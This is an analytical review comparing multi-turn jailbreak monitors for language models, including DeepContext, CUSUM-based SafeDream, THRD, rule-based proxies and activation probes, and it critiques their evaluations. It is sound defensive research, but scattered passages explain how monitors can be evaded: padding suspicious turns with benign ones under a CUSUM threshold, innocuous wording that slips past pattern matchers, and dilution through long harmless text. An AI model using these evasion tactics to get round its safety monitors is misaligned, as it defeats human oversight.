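The delays also leave out every hallucination that a detector missed, so a detector that catches only the obvious cases will look fast. The GRU with CUSUM missed more than the two per-token scores did. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay of all the tokens left in the answer, average delays were between 56 and 66 tokens.

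Memory should matter more for detecting multi-turn attacks than for detecting hallucinations, but some evidence suggests that elaborate ways of accumulating scores add little when each score already reflects the conversation history. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard to score the whole red-teaming conversation so far after every turn. They compared a single threshold on these scores with a sequential test that learns a separate model of the scores for each step. One version of the test caught the most unsafe conversations, but the threshold raised alarms earlier. Llama Guard's scores limited every method, and each caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations.

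### Where conversations break the assumptions

Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that each prompt in a conversation may be a reaction to everything before it, so a monitor should look for changes in how messages depend on the past. The generalised CUSUM in the survey by Xie and colleagues handles this dependence by replacing each log-likelihood ratio with one conditional on the history. It remains near-optimal if the average evidence per turn stabilises over time.

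Fifty turns leave little time for that, and the conditional ratio is also hard to compute. The address question might add 2 to the evidence of misuse after the remark about the former partner, but 0 after the wedding story. Both histories could have the same running total, so the memory has to hold what the user wrote as well as how suspicious it was.

Attackers' behaviour is also unknown in advance. A standard remedy is to compute the CUSUM for every candidate type of attack and take the highest. This requires one running sum per type when the list is short, but if the types span a continuous range, the monitor generally can't update the calculation turn by turn and has to reprocess a window of past messages. Each extra candidate also makes a false alarm more likely, so the threshold has to rise. When Itkin let the detector search for the direction of change among the GRU's 64 state values,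 the delay grew from 11.5 to 18.1 tokens.

An attacker who adapts is a harder problem, because Lorden's worst case covers the timing of the change and the history before it but not what happens afterwards. In the CUSUM example with a threshold of 3, a user can send a message worth +2, follow it with four benign ones, and repeat this indefinitely without causing an alarm, so he gets one useful turn in every five. Training on heavily padded attacks would make this harder by reducing the credit for quiet turns. It would also reduce the weight of each suspicious turn, as in the earlier example where it fell from 2.48 to 1.61, so the monitor would take longer to catch attackers who don't pad.

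## Does a learned gated memory catch attacks spread over many turns?

DeepContext, a monitor that uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU) as its memory of a conversation, caught 83% of the multi-turn attacks in its developers' test. None of the nine other monitors they tried caught more than 61%. It is less clear whether the gates explain the lead, because the developers report no test of the system without its memory. Albrethsen and colleagues, who published DeepContext in February 2026, work at Highflame, which sells security products for AI systems. Their paper is the clearest published case of a monitor with this kind of memory.

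### From message to score

DeepContext first passes each message through a fine-tuned BERT, a small transformer that produces a list of numbers for every token. A learned weighting called task attention then combines these lists into one turn embedding, e_t. Task attention gives more weight to tokens relevant to known safety policies, such as a policy against jailbreaks.

The embedding goes into the bottom layer of a three-layer GRU, and each higher layer takes the state of the layer below as its input. Each layer has 2,048 units, and the GRU has about 69 million weights in total.

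A projection φ then expands the GRU's state h_t into a longer list. DeepContext joins this list end to end with the turn embedding and passes the result to a classifier, which is a feed-forward network:

```
R_t   = [φ(h_t) ; e_t]
score = σ(classifier(R_t))
```

The e_t in the first line bypasses the memory. Albrethsen and colleagues added it because they feared that the recurrent state would smooth out a strong signal from a single message. The GRU's weighted average could do this. Suppose an openly harmful message gives a candidate of 1, the memory is empty, and every layer has a write strength of 0.3. The bottom layer then stores 0.30. If each higher layer reads the value below it with a weight of 1, the next layer stores 0.09 and the top layer stores 0.03.

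Wide-open gates would let the harmful message through, but they would also erase older evidence. With the bypass, the classifier receives the current message at full strength even if the gates are nearly closed. But when the next message arrives, its embedding replaces the old one, and whatever the gates didn't write to the GRU's state is lost. The bypass also doesn't help with the question about someone's new address, because any reason for suspicion has to come from that state.

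The method description covers only how user messages are encoded, but two sample transcripts also list a score after every assistant reply. If the GRU updates after both kinds of message, the keep factor applies twice per turn, so keeping 95% per update means keeping about 90% per turn.

### Training on the hard cases

Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious. They name nine public or academic sources, which supply 169,657 of the conversations (39%). The full collection is proprietary.

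With four benign conversations for every malicious one, a network can reach a low average error mainly by becoming very confident about ordinary chats. Focal loss reduces this incentive. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the loss is

```
loss = -(1 - p)^γ × ln(p)
```

This is the usual classification loss when γ = 0. DeepContext uses γ = 2, which shrinks the loss on any conversation the network already classifies well.

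| Probability given to the correct label | Usual loss | Multiplied by | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.16 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.81 | 1.865 |

The badly misjudged conversation in the last row counts 22 times as much as the easy one in the first row under the usual loss, and about 1,770 times as much under focal loss. This probably helps the memory, because the bypass can classify many of the easy conversations from a single message. More of the training then goes to slow attacks and to benign chats that resemble them. However, focal loss gives the same extra weight to conversations with a wrong label.

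Focal loss also changes what the score means. If 91% of conversations of some kind are attacks, the usual loss is lowest at a score of 0.91, but focal loss is lowest at about 0.70. An alarm threshold of 0.5 is unaffected because the distortion is symmetrical around that point. But a designer who wanted to sum the scores with CUSUM would first have to convert them back into probabilities.

Training took one pass over the data in batches of 512, or about 854 updates. The learning rate was 0.00001, and the optimiser, AdamW, usually moves a weight by no more than roughly the learning rate per update. An update gate's bias could therefore move by only about 0.01 during training. If the bias alone sets the write strength, a strength of 0.05 needs a bias of about −2.94.

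Albrethsen and colleagues don't mention a special starting bias. If they used the common default near 0, the memory began with a half-life of one update. Training could still have lengthened it by adjusting the gates' other weights, since each gate has thousands of them and small changes can add up. The paper doesn't include the gate values that would show whether this happened.

### Results on 1,010 conversations

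The test set contains 210 attacks from six sources and 800 benign conversations from four. DeepContext had a recall of 0.83, so it caught about 174 attacks. Its precision of 0.86 implies that it flagged about 202 conversations, of which about 28 were benign. That gives a false positive rate of about 3.5%, which Albrethsen and colleagues don't report. The table shows the same calculation for six of the other monitors.

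| Monitor | F1 | Recall | Precision | Implied false positive rate | Mean turns to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 3.5% | 4.24 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5.0% | 5.83 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 3.1% | 5.03 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 3.4% | 5.73 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.8% | 3.12 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 5.9% | 6.09 |
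| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 1.8% | 8.00 |

Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier with 86 million parameters. GPT-5 Nano is a general language model prompted to act as a judge. Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 are language models built for moderation, and Azure Prompt Shield is a commercial service.

The comparison with GPT-5 Nano is the most useful because the two monitors have nearly the same false positive rate, so a lower alarm threshold can't explain why DeepContext caught more attacks. DeepContext caught 83% and GPT-5 Nano caught 55%. With 210 attacks, the margin of error on DeepContext's recall is about five percentage points either way, far smaller than the gap.

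The 3.5% false-alarm rate is an average over very different kinds of benign conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues noticed false alarms in complex function-calling conversations, where the assistant operates other software and the text can resemble an attempt to inject code. If all 28 false alarms came from the test's 200 function-calling conversations, the rate would be 14% for those and zero for the other 600. Attacks would also be much rarer in live traffic than in this test, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

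A mean of 4.24 turns to detection is hard to judge without knowing when each attack succeeded. An alarm at turn four is early if the assistant would have given the harmful answer at turn seven, but too late if it gave the answer at turn three. Missing difficult attacks can also lower a monitor's average. Qwen3Guard has the shortest detection time in the table but catches barely a third of the attacks, and Albrethsen and colleagues attribute its speed to catching mainly the obvious ones.

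DeepContext takes 19 milliseconds per turn on a graphics processor and 474 milliseconds without one. The paper gives two figures for Granite Guardian, 125 milliseconds in the results table and 1,430 in the discussion, so DeepContext is either about 7 or about 75 times as fast.

### Dilution in long transcripts

Albrethsen and colleagues tested four of the language-model monitors twice, once with the full transcript and once with only the last five turns. None had a higher F1 with the full transcript.

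| Monitor | Full transcript | Last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The main comparison with DeepContext uses the scores in the right-hand column, which come from the better of these monitors' two settings. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute the pattern to dilution, since the harmful part makes up a shrinking share of the text as the conversation grows.

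Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested this explanation in *LongGuard*. They placed harmful and harmless samples inside neutral Wikipedia text and ran 15 guardrail configurations on the combined text. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, average recall on the harmful samples fell from 76% to 25%. To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, they also filled the same lengths with repeated copies of the harmful sample. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%, which suggests that dilution lowers recall more than length does.

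Longer inputs lower recall partly because a transformer's attention weights add up to 1, so every added passage competes with the harmful one for attention. In six guardrails that Chen and colleagues examined more closely, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value. Showing these guardrails only the harmful passage raised average recall from 48% to 70%. Shortening the input was not enough by itself, since showing them an equally short piece of the surrounding text instead lowered recall to 24%.

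Llama Guard 4's recall had already fallen from 56% to 25% at about 1,000 words, a length an ordinary seven-turn conversation can reach. But a chat differs from a Wikipedia article because its harmless parts often bear on the harmful ones. The remark about the former partner, for example, is harmless, but a monitor needs to keep it. General language models also found fewer of the harmful sentences in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) when harmless ones were added and the number of harmful ones stayed fixed.

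Shorter input doesn't help every detector. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* describes a detector that checks whether a text would change a model's weights in the same direction as known unsafe prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, it separated human-written attacks from real benign chats best when it scored one user message at a time. On Qwen2.5-7B, it worked best with the full history, although it did little better than chance on that model.

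A recurrent memory can suffer from dilution too. If a GRU's gates open for small talk, each harmless message dilutes the earlier evidence. Averaging causes a similar problem for probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes that average over all tokens do worse on long prompts than a new design called MultiMax. DeepContext would have an advantage if its gates stayed nearly closed during small talk, but Albrethsen and colleagues don't report its results by conversation length.

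### Does the gate deserve the credit?

Albrethsen and colleagues attribute DeepContext's success to its recurrent memory, but they don't report the simplest check, which is to repeat the test with the GRU's state reset to zero before every message. The bypass would still deliver each message to the classifier, so any fall in recall would measure what the memory contributes. They also don't report training a second version with a constant keep factor, which would show whether the memory needs learned gates.

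DeepContext does include a test on single prompts, where the memory starts empty and adds no information. Its F1 was 0.98 on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests and similar-sounding benign ones.

| Monitor | F1 on single prompts | DeepContext's lead | F1 on conversations | DeepContext's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
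| Llama Guard 4 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

DeepContext's lead over the two best rivals is no larger on conversations than on single prompts, so a better encoder or more suitable training data could explain it without any memory. Its lead over Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard is roughly three times as large on conversations as on single prompts, as we would expect if its memory helps. The two tests differ in difficulty and in their mix of attacks, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable.

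One sample transcript hints that earlier turns affect the score. The user asks who is authorised to change the model, then asks who the model thinks he is. The last question would be harmless in most conversations, but DeepContext gave it a score of 0.54 and blocked it. Without a score for the same question on its own, we can't tell how much of the 0.54 came from memory.

Conversation length could also help a monitor detect attacks, but it can't explain most of the result. The attacks have a median of 7 turns and a maximum of 49, while the benign conversations have a median of 4 and a maximum of 18. A recurrent network can learn to count turns, and a rule that flagged every conversation at turn 19 would have no false positives on this test. However, DeepContext raises its alarms at turn 4.24 on average, and at least half of the benign conversations last four turns or more. A monitor that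 relied on length would have flagged far more than 3.5% of them.

A more serious concern is that the training and test sets share three sources, which supply 70 of the 210 test attacks and 200 of the 800 benign test conversations. Albrethsen and colleagues kept the individual test conversations out of the training data, but conversations from one source often share a style or a generating program. Training on the test's sources greatly helped one classifier in the GuardChain experiments, and DeepContext may have had a similar advantage over monitors trained on other data. Outsiders can't check for further overlap because the full training set is proprietary, and the paper gives no results by source.

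Albrethsen and colleagues also describe the gate incorrectly, which could mislead anyone who tries to rebuild the system. They write that z determines how much of the old context "should be carried forward", but their equation multiplies the old state by 1 − z, so a high z means that little of it carries forward. The equation is the standard GRU, so the error is probably only in the wording.

### Monitors that were tested without their memory

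As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of DeepContext or another conversation monitor that uses a GRU. The closest evidence comes from systems that combine turns in other ways and whose developers did test them with the relevant part removed.

Hu and colleagues kept the same turn encoder and changed only how the monitor combines the turns. Their test had 14,038 conversations. They also removed test conversations whose first or last user message, or whose opening or closing pair of turns, matched the training data. In the table, "turn summaries" are embeddings of whole messages, much like DeepContext's.

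| How the monitor combines turns | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of turn summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Attention over turn summaries | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Attention over turn summaries and individual tokens | 92.1% | 2.8% |

Combining turn summaries with a learned method caught 15 percentage points more attacks than averaging them, at a similar false positive rate. This is good evidence that relations between turns carry information that an average loses. Access to individual tokens then cut false positives by almost half. A recurrent monitor like DeepContext can't go back to earlier tokens, so it may not match that reduction. Hu and colleagues' monitor keeps up to 24 turns and can compare any two of them, so its results don't show whether a fixed-size gated memory would do as well.

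In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) paired each attack with a benign conversation, written by GPT-4o, on the same topic and with a similar number of turns. This controlled for two of the differences that complicate DeepContext's test. Their monitor reads the chat model's internal state, uses a small transformer to predict how that state will change over the next turns, and adds up the risk with CUSUM. On average, it raised an alarm 1.11 turns before the chat model first complied with a harmful request.

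Without the small transformer, the warning came only 0.30 turns ahead, and F1 fell from 0.891 to 0.775. The fall in F1 is doubtful, because the reduced system's recall of 83.0% and false positive rate of 9.8% would give an F1 of about 0.86 with one benign conversation per attack. The reduced system also had some memory, because CUSUM carried evidence forward and the chat model's internal state reflected the whole conversation so far. The experiment therefore supports modelling how a conversation develops, but it doesn't compare a monitor with memory to one without.

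Results from a state-space monitor are less favourable to recurrence, though they cover only single prompts. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, Thapliyal (2026) trained a two-layer state-space classifier on token embeddings from a small Mamba model. A logistic regression on the plain average of those embeddings did as well or better on every detection measure. The regression ranked every harmful prompt above every benign one on three benchmarks, including JailbreakBench. The test had only 80 benign prompts, and the training data included goals from JailbreakBench, so the perfect scores probably overstate both classifiers' performance. Even so, the results suggest that a high score on single prompts is little evidence that a recurrent layer helps.

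Thapliyal values the recurrent version for what one can prove about it. Suppose an attacker can change each token's input to a linear memory by at most d. With a constant keep factor a below 1, all the changes together can move the memory by at most d/(1 − a), which is 3.3d when a is 0.7 and 20d when a is 0.95. When a is 1, the possible shift grows with every token, so no single limit holds for all lengths. The proof covers a simple linear classifier, not a GRU. In a test on toxic comments, a training penalty that pushed the memory towards forgetting raised the share of comments with a guaranteed classification from 41% to 59%.

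## Do simpler rules or full-history models do as well?

Two papers have tested a GRU against other kinds of memory on the same conversations. In both, the GRU separated attacks from benign use better than the simpler memories, but less well than a model that kept the whole conversation. Most other alternatives to learned gates come from papers that didn't test a recurrent memory, so we have to judge each on its own evidence.

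### Counting suspicious messages

Many companies check requests in a proxy, a program between their application and the language model that has to decide in well under a millisecond. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proposes a fixed formula for such proxies. Text patterns sort suspicious phrases into categories with weights, such as 0.5 for trying to give the assistant an unrestricted role and 0.3 for claiming an administrator's permission. A message's score is the sum of the weights it matches, up to 1. The conversation's score is

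```
score = peak + 0.45 × match ratio + 0.15 × (categories - 1) + bonuses
```

The peak is the highest message score so far, and the match ratio is the share of messages that match any pattern. The third term counts the different categories matched and is never negative. One bonus adds 0.2 when scores rise strictly over the last three or more messages, and another adds 0.7 when a user keeps sending nearly the same message. The proxy blocks the request when the total score reaches 0.7.

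Suppose four messages score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, with the two matches in different categories. The total is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.875, so the proxy blocks the request. A weighted average that counts the last message twice as much as the first would give only 0.23.

The peak never fades, but the match ratio is an average, so harmless messages dilute it. If no bonus applies, a user who sends 40 harmless messages can then send 31 messages of weight 0.5, all in one category, before the 32nd triggers the block. CUSUM avoids this because its total never falls below zero, however long the harmless opening.

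Corll reports that the formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.20% of 10,066 benign conversations. Of the 54 attacks it missed, 39 matched only categories with a weight of 0.3, and in too few messages. The other 15 opened with harmless messages, which lowered the match ratio.

Recall depends sharply on the persistence factor, the 0.45 in the formula. Raising it from 0.375 to 0.400 lifted recall from 77.4% to 89.8%. Corll calls this jump a phase transition, but it follows from arithmetic. If every message matches one category of weight 0.3, the conversation scores 0.3 plus the persistence factor, which reaches the threshold of 0.7 at exactly 0.4. With a category weight of 0.35, the jump would come at 0.35. The jump therefore reflects the designer's choice of weights and is weak evidence of how attackers behave.

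The 90.8% figure is probably too optimistic for real attacks. Corll assembled nearly all the attack conversations from sentences that fall into the monitor's own categories, so the test mainly measures how well the formula combines matches. Corll also describes tuning the formula on one set of conversations and testing it on another, but reports the same conversation counts and scores for both, which suggests that the two sets overlap.

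The formula detected none of the attacks in two collections of innocuously worded attacks. One was SafeMTData, where SafeDream, the CUSUM-based monitor from the previous section, reached 89.7% recall. The man who asks for his former partner's address would also score 0 throughout, because neither of his revealing messages contains a suspicious phrase. A rule for combining scores can't recover evidence that the message scorer missed.

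### A fixed rule, a GRU and the full transcript

Mishra and colleagues compared all three on their eight-turn conversations with harmless twins. Their monitor, CRA-Net, contains a two-layer GRU, so DeepContext is not the only published conversation monitor with this kind of memory. CRA stands for Conversational Risk Accumulation. After every turn, the GRU reads eight measurements, three of which also make up the fixed rule:

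```
risk = 0.35 × topic drift + 0.45 × sensitive disclosures + 0.20 × decline in refusals
```

A conversation's score is its highest risk at any turn. The table gives AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign conversation. Random guessing gives 0.5. The order-free network uses only the highest value of each measurement, so it has no information about when anything happened.

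| Method | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.598 | 0.569 |
| Order-free network | 0.787 | 0.799 |
| GRU | 0.993 | 0.829 |
| GRU with extra training objective | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4o-mini, full transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Paraphrasing the conversations reduced the plain GRU's lead over the order-free network from 0.21 to 0.03, so much of the original lead came from repeated templates in the test set. The extra objective, which penalised the GRU for encoding the type of attack, made its score stable. GPT-4o-mini ranked all of these conversations correctly without being trained on them.

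The GRU often failed on types of attack absent from its training data. When Mishra and colleagues trained it on two types and tested it on the third, AUROC was 1.000, 0.447 or 0.000, depending on the type they left out. At 0.000, the GRU ranked every benign conversation as more suspicious than every attack. The attacks in that test gathered facts about fictional people, while their harmless twins discussed figures such as Marie Curie and mentioned more real names and places, so the disclosure measurement was higher for the harmless conversations. With four training types instead of two, the average AUROC on unseen types rose from 0.38 to 0.63.

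The results were better on 750 attacks from a human red-teaming collection and 222 ordinary chats, all three turns long. The GRU scored 0.919 without training on them. Among guardrails that read the full transcript, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 but Llama Guard 3 only 0.695, so full access doesn't guarantee a good score. However, the attacks and the chats came from different collections, and a monitor can raise its score by recognising which collection a conversation came from.

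A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. At the threshold set on the synthetic conversations, the GRU caught only 20.7% of the human attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. For a version trained on five attack types, a threshold of 0.476 flagged every ordinary chat in the sample, while 0.492 flagged none of 1,000. Mishra and colleagues sensibly recommend setting the threshold on ordinary chats, but they measured the zero false positives on the same chats they used to set it. Because the two thresholds are so close, a small change in the traffic could make the monitor flag nearly every chat.

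CRA-Net also loses much of a recurrent memory's speed advantage. The GRU takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation, but computing the measurements takes 73 milliseconds per turn at that length and 1,743 milliseconds per turn at 128 turns, because the program recomputes them over the whole conversation.

Yan and colleagues made the other direct comparison, using conversations averaging about five turns. They gave three networks the same features from the chat model's internal state. A transformer with access to all earlier turns reached an AUROC of 0.908, a GRU 0.856, and a network that processes each turn alone 0.517. When they shuffled the turns, the transformer fell to 0.633 and the GRU to 0.608, so both had relied on the order.

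The near-chance AUROC of 0.517 for single turns is hard to reconcile with the test of SafeDream without its transformer. That version used only single-turn risk scores and CUSUM, but its error rates, given in the previous section, imply an AUROC of at least 0.75. The GRU's advantage over single-turn scoring is therefore probably smaller than the gap between 0.856 and 0.517.

### CUSUM with simulated futures

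SafeDream uses a learned model to score risk but a fixed rule to accumulate it. Before each reply, it condenses the chat model's internal state into 69 numbers, and a small network turns these into a risk r between 0 and 1. The running total is

```
G_t = max(0, G_(t-1) + ln(r_t / (1 - r_t)) - κ)
```

The constant κ is the average log-odds of risk in benign conversations. An alarm follows when G reaches a threshold A.

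With this κ, a benign turn contributes zero on average, whereas CUSUM works best when that average is negative. Random variation will therefore push the total up over time in benign conversations, although Yan and colleagues expect it to stay near zero. If the contributions are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the expected total is 1.3 after five turns and 5.1 after fifty. Tests on short conversations would barely show this problem. A slightly higher κ, like the midpoint that Itkin used for hallucinations, would prevent it.

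When G is below A but above a lower limit, SafeDream simulates eight continuations of the chat with attack messages and eight with benign ones. For each, it draws random messages from the training data, uses its transformer to predict how the chat model's state would change over three turns, and continues the CUSUM. SafeDream raises an alarm if the average final total for the attack simulations exceeds the benign average by more than a second threshold. For example, if the averages are 6 and 1, the gap compared with that threshold is 5.

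The gap measures how easily an attacker could make the chat model comply from this point. It doesn't directly measure whether this user intends to try, because the simulated messages come from other people's conversations.

The table compares SafeDream with TARS, the strongest competing method in the test, which retrains the chat model itself. Lead is the average number of turns between the alarm and the chat model's first harmful reply.

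| Benchmark | SafeDream F1 | False positives | Lead | TARS F1 | False positives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 0.891 | 7.9% | 1.11 | 0.876 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| SafeDialBench | 0.901 | 6.6% | 1.20 | 0.847 | 5.7% | 0.55 |
| SafeMTData | 0.904 | 8.0% | 1.06 | 0.832 | 4.2% | 0.31 |

SafeDream warns earlier than TARS but flags more benign conversations on every benchmark. An alarm with a lead of zero would still come in time, because the monitor runs before the chat model replies. The stateless guardrails all had negative leads, but the comparison is partly unfair. Yan and colleagues set up WildGuard, for instance, to judge replies, so it couldn't raise an alarm until the harmful reply existed.

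They also removed parts of SafeDream to find out what each contributes. These are the results on XGuard-Train.

| Version | Recall | False positives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without simulation | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Simulated attacks only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |

The simulation accounts for about half the lead, and the comparison with benign futures prevents many false alarms. But the simulation can only add alarms, so removing it should not have raised the false positive rate. Something else must have changed, perhaps the thresholds or the risk scorer, whose training also uses simulated futures.

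Yan and colleagues credit CUSUM with suppressing false alarms, but removing it also raised recall and lead, as a lower threshold would. With one benign conversation per attack, the recall and false positive rates in the table imply an F1 of about 0.90 with or without CUSUM. A fair test would compare the two versions at the same false positive rate.

### Discounting history by the current risk

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, avoid training altogether and prompt a language model to judge each turn. It rates the new message from 1 to 5, judges whether the conversation so far looks malicious, and in some cases checks whether the assistant's last reply could help an attacker. With R for the rating of the new message, the risk score is

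```
F = R + (1 - (R - 1)/4) × H
H = sqrt(α h² + β r²)
```

Here h and r are the previous turn's verdicts on the history and the reply. Each is a fixed positive number if the verdict was bad and 0 otherwise, and α and β are their weights. The factor in front of H acts like a gate that depends only on the new message. It is 1 for a harmless message, 0.5 for a rating of 3, and 0 for a rating of 5, where no support from history is needed.

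THRD answers normally up to a score of 2, answers with safety constraints up to 3.5, and refuses above that. If the two bad verdicts together give H = 2, a message rated 3 scores 4 and THRD refuses it. Without those verdicts, the same message would score 3 and get a constrained answer. With H = 2, even small talk rated 1 scores 3 and gets a constrained answer.

Unlike a GRU, THRD doesn't carry one risk score into the next. Its verdicts last one turn, and the model re-reads the whole conversation to judge the history again. Two other rules reach further back. The first adds a penalty when the score hasn't fallen over three turns. Ma and colleagues describe this as detecting an increase, but equal scores also meet their condition, so three turns of small talk can trigger the penalty. The second makes THRD refuse every message in the conversation after its first refusal, even if that refusal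 was a mistake.

THRD greatly reduced the success of X-Teaming, a system of cooperating language models that adapts its attack over up to seven turns. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on harmful requests from HarmBench. PROACT and SAGE are single-turn defences that Ma and colleagues applied at every turn.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.7% |
| PROACT | 63.5% | 47.4% |
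| SAGE | 86.2% | 17.5% |
| THRD | 4.0% | 1.6% |

On Llama-3-8B, judging the conversation history mattered much more than making the refusal permanent. Removing the history judgement raised the attack's success rate from 1.6% to 26.1%, while removing the permanent refusal raised it only to 5.2%.

The exact discounting formula made little difference. Ma and colleagues tested PROACT against the Tempest attack, giving history full weight, half weight, or more weight for riskier messages, and the attack's success rate stayed below 2% each time. But X-Teaming would have been a better test, because PROACT already held Tempest to about 3% without using any history.

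THRD's false positive rate on conversations is unknown. Ma and colleagues tested it on XSTest, a set of single prompts, where THRD raised the refusal rate from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama. Single prompts have no history to discount, no trend and no earlier refusal, so XSTest doesn't test any part of THRD's memory. THRD's checks take 15 to 22 seconds per turn, compared with 19 milliseconds for DeepContext.

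### Averages and peaks over tokens

Probes on a chat model's activations face the same question within a single input. A probe can score every token, and a pooling rule then turns the token scores s_1 to s_n into one number:

```
mean:                 (s_1 + ... + s_n) / n
maximum:              highest s_j
moving average:       highest E_j, where E_j = 0.5 s_j + 0.5 E_(j-1)
rolling mean:         highest average of 10 neighbouring tokens
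```

Suppose a harmful passage contains ten neighbouring tokens that score 1, and all other tokens score 0. The last column shows a false signal from one stray token.

| Pooling rule | Passage in 100 tokens | Passage in 10,000 tokens | Stray token in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Maximum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moving average | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| Rolling mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

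Taking the mean over a long input dilutes the passage's high scores. The maximum preserves the highest score, but one noisy benign token can score just as high, and this becomes more likely as the input grows. If one benign token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, about 10% of benign inputs with 100,000 tokens will cause a false alarm. The rolling mean reduces this risk by requiring several high scores close together. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* credits the rolling mean to McKenzie and colleagues (2025).

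The Gemini researchers tested pooling rules for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short inputs because training on long ones required more than ten times the resources. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Their MultiMax design replaces the weighted average with a maximum. It takes the highest token score from each of several scorers and adds these scores together. Another design applies attention within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest window score.

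This last probe did about as well as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the error further, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers say they have not fully solved the problem of multi-turn conversations, and that their probes don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

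The moving average has a half-life of one token, but the highest value it reaches does not decay. This kind of pooling rule can't add the remark in turn two to the question in turn eight. It can still benefit from both because the chat model's activations during turn eight reflect the earlier text, so the probe depends on the chat model to carry the earlier information forward.

### Keeping the recent messages

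The hierarchical attention detector from Hu and colleagues comes closest to eliminating forgetting. It can attend to individual tokens as well as message summaries, so it can still use the earlier remark about the former partner when the user asks the address question.

Encoding each message separately keeps the amount of computation manageable. In each layer, 25 summaries (one for the conversation and up to 24 for messages) attend to one another and to at most 6,144 tokens, which takes about 154,000 comparisons. Joining the messages would take 37.7 million. In a live conversation, the monitor could also save its encodings and process only the new message. The saved token embeddings would contain about 4.7 million numbers, 768 times as many as DeepContext's hidden state.

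The detector still forgets, but abruptly, because it keeps only the most recent 24 messages. It also cuts each message after 256 tokens. User messages and replies count separately, so 24 messages cover about 12 turns. The remark in turn two would stay available in full until turn 13, and the detector would drop it at turn 14. The invented eight-turn conversation fits within this limit, but the 49-turn attack in DeepContext's test would not.

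Hu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.94, which is 0.07 above Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model they tested, with half its false positive rate. Part of that lead may arise because a detector trained on the datasets' labels can learn their labeling conventions, while a general model has to infer them. Some datasets label every attempted jailbreak as an attack, and others label only successful ones.

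### What each method remembers

| Method | What it stores | How it forgets | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 6,144 numbers | Learned gates | 210 attacks, 800 benign conversations |
| CRA-Net | GRU state, plus the text for its measurements | Learned gates | Synthetic eight-turn conversations; 972 three-turn ones |
| Peak-plus-accumulation | Peak, match ratio, categories, recent messages | Small talk dilutes the match ratio; the peak stays | 588 mostly assembled attacks, 10,066 benign conversations |
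| SafeDream | 69 numbers and the user's encoded message for each turn, plus one total | Low-risk turns lower the total, but not below zero | Three attack benchmarks with matched benign conversations |
| THRD | Transcript, last verdicts and scores, any refusal | Current risk discounts the verdicts; refusals stay | Two multi-turn attacks and one single-turn attack, all automated; single benign prompts |
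| Gemini probes | Pooled token scores | A mean dilutes; a maximum never fades | Short, long and multi-turn cyber requests |
| Hierarchical attention | Up to 24 messages of 256 tokens | Drops the oldest message completely | 14,038 conversations |

The scores in these papers can't be ranked against each other. THRD counts attacks that obtained a harmful answer, while the others count conversations or requests that a monitor classified correctly. F1 also depends on the share of attacks in the test data, which is about half in SafeDream's test but under 6% in Corll's. With the same recall and false positive rate, SafeDream's F1 on XGuard-Train would drop from 0.89 to about 0.55 if the share of attacks matched Corll's.

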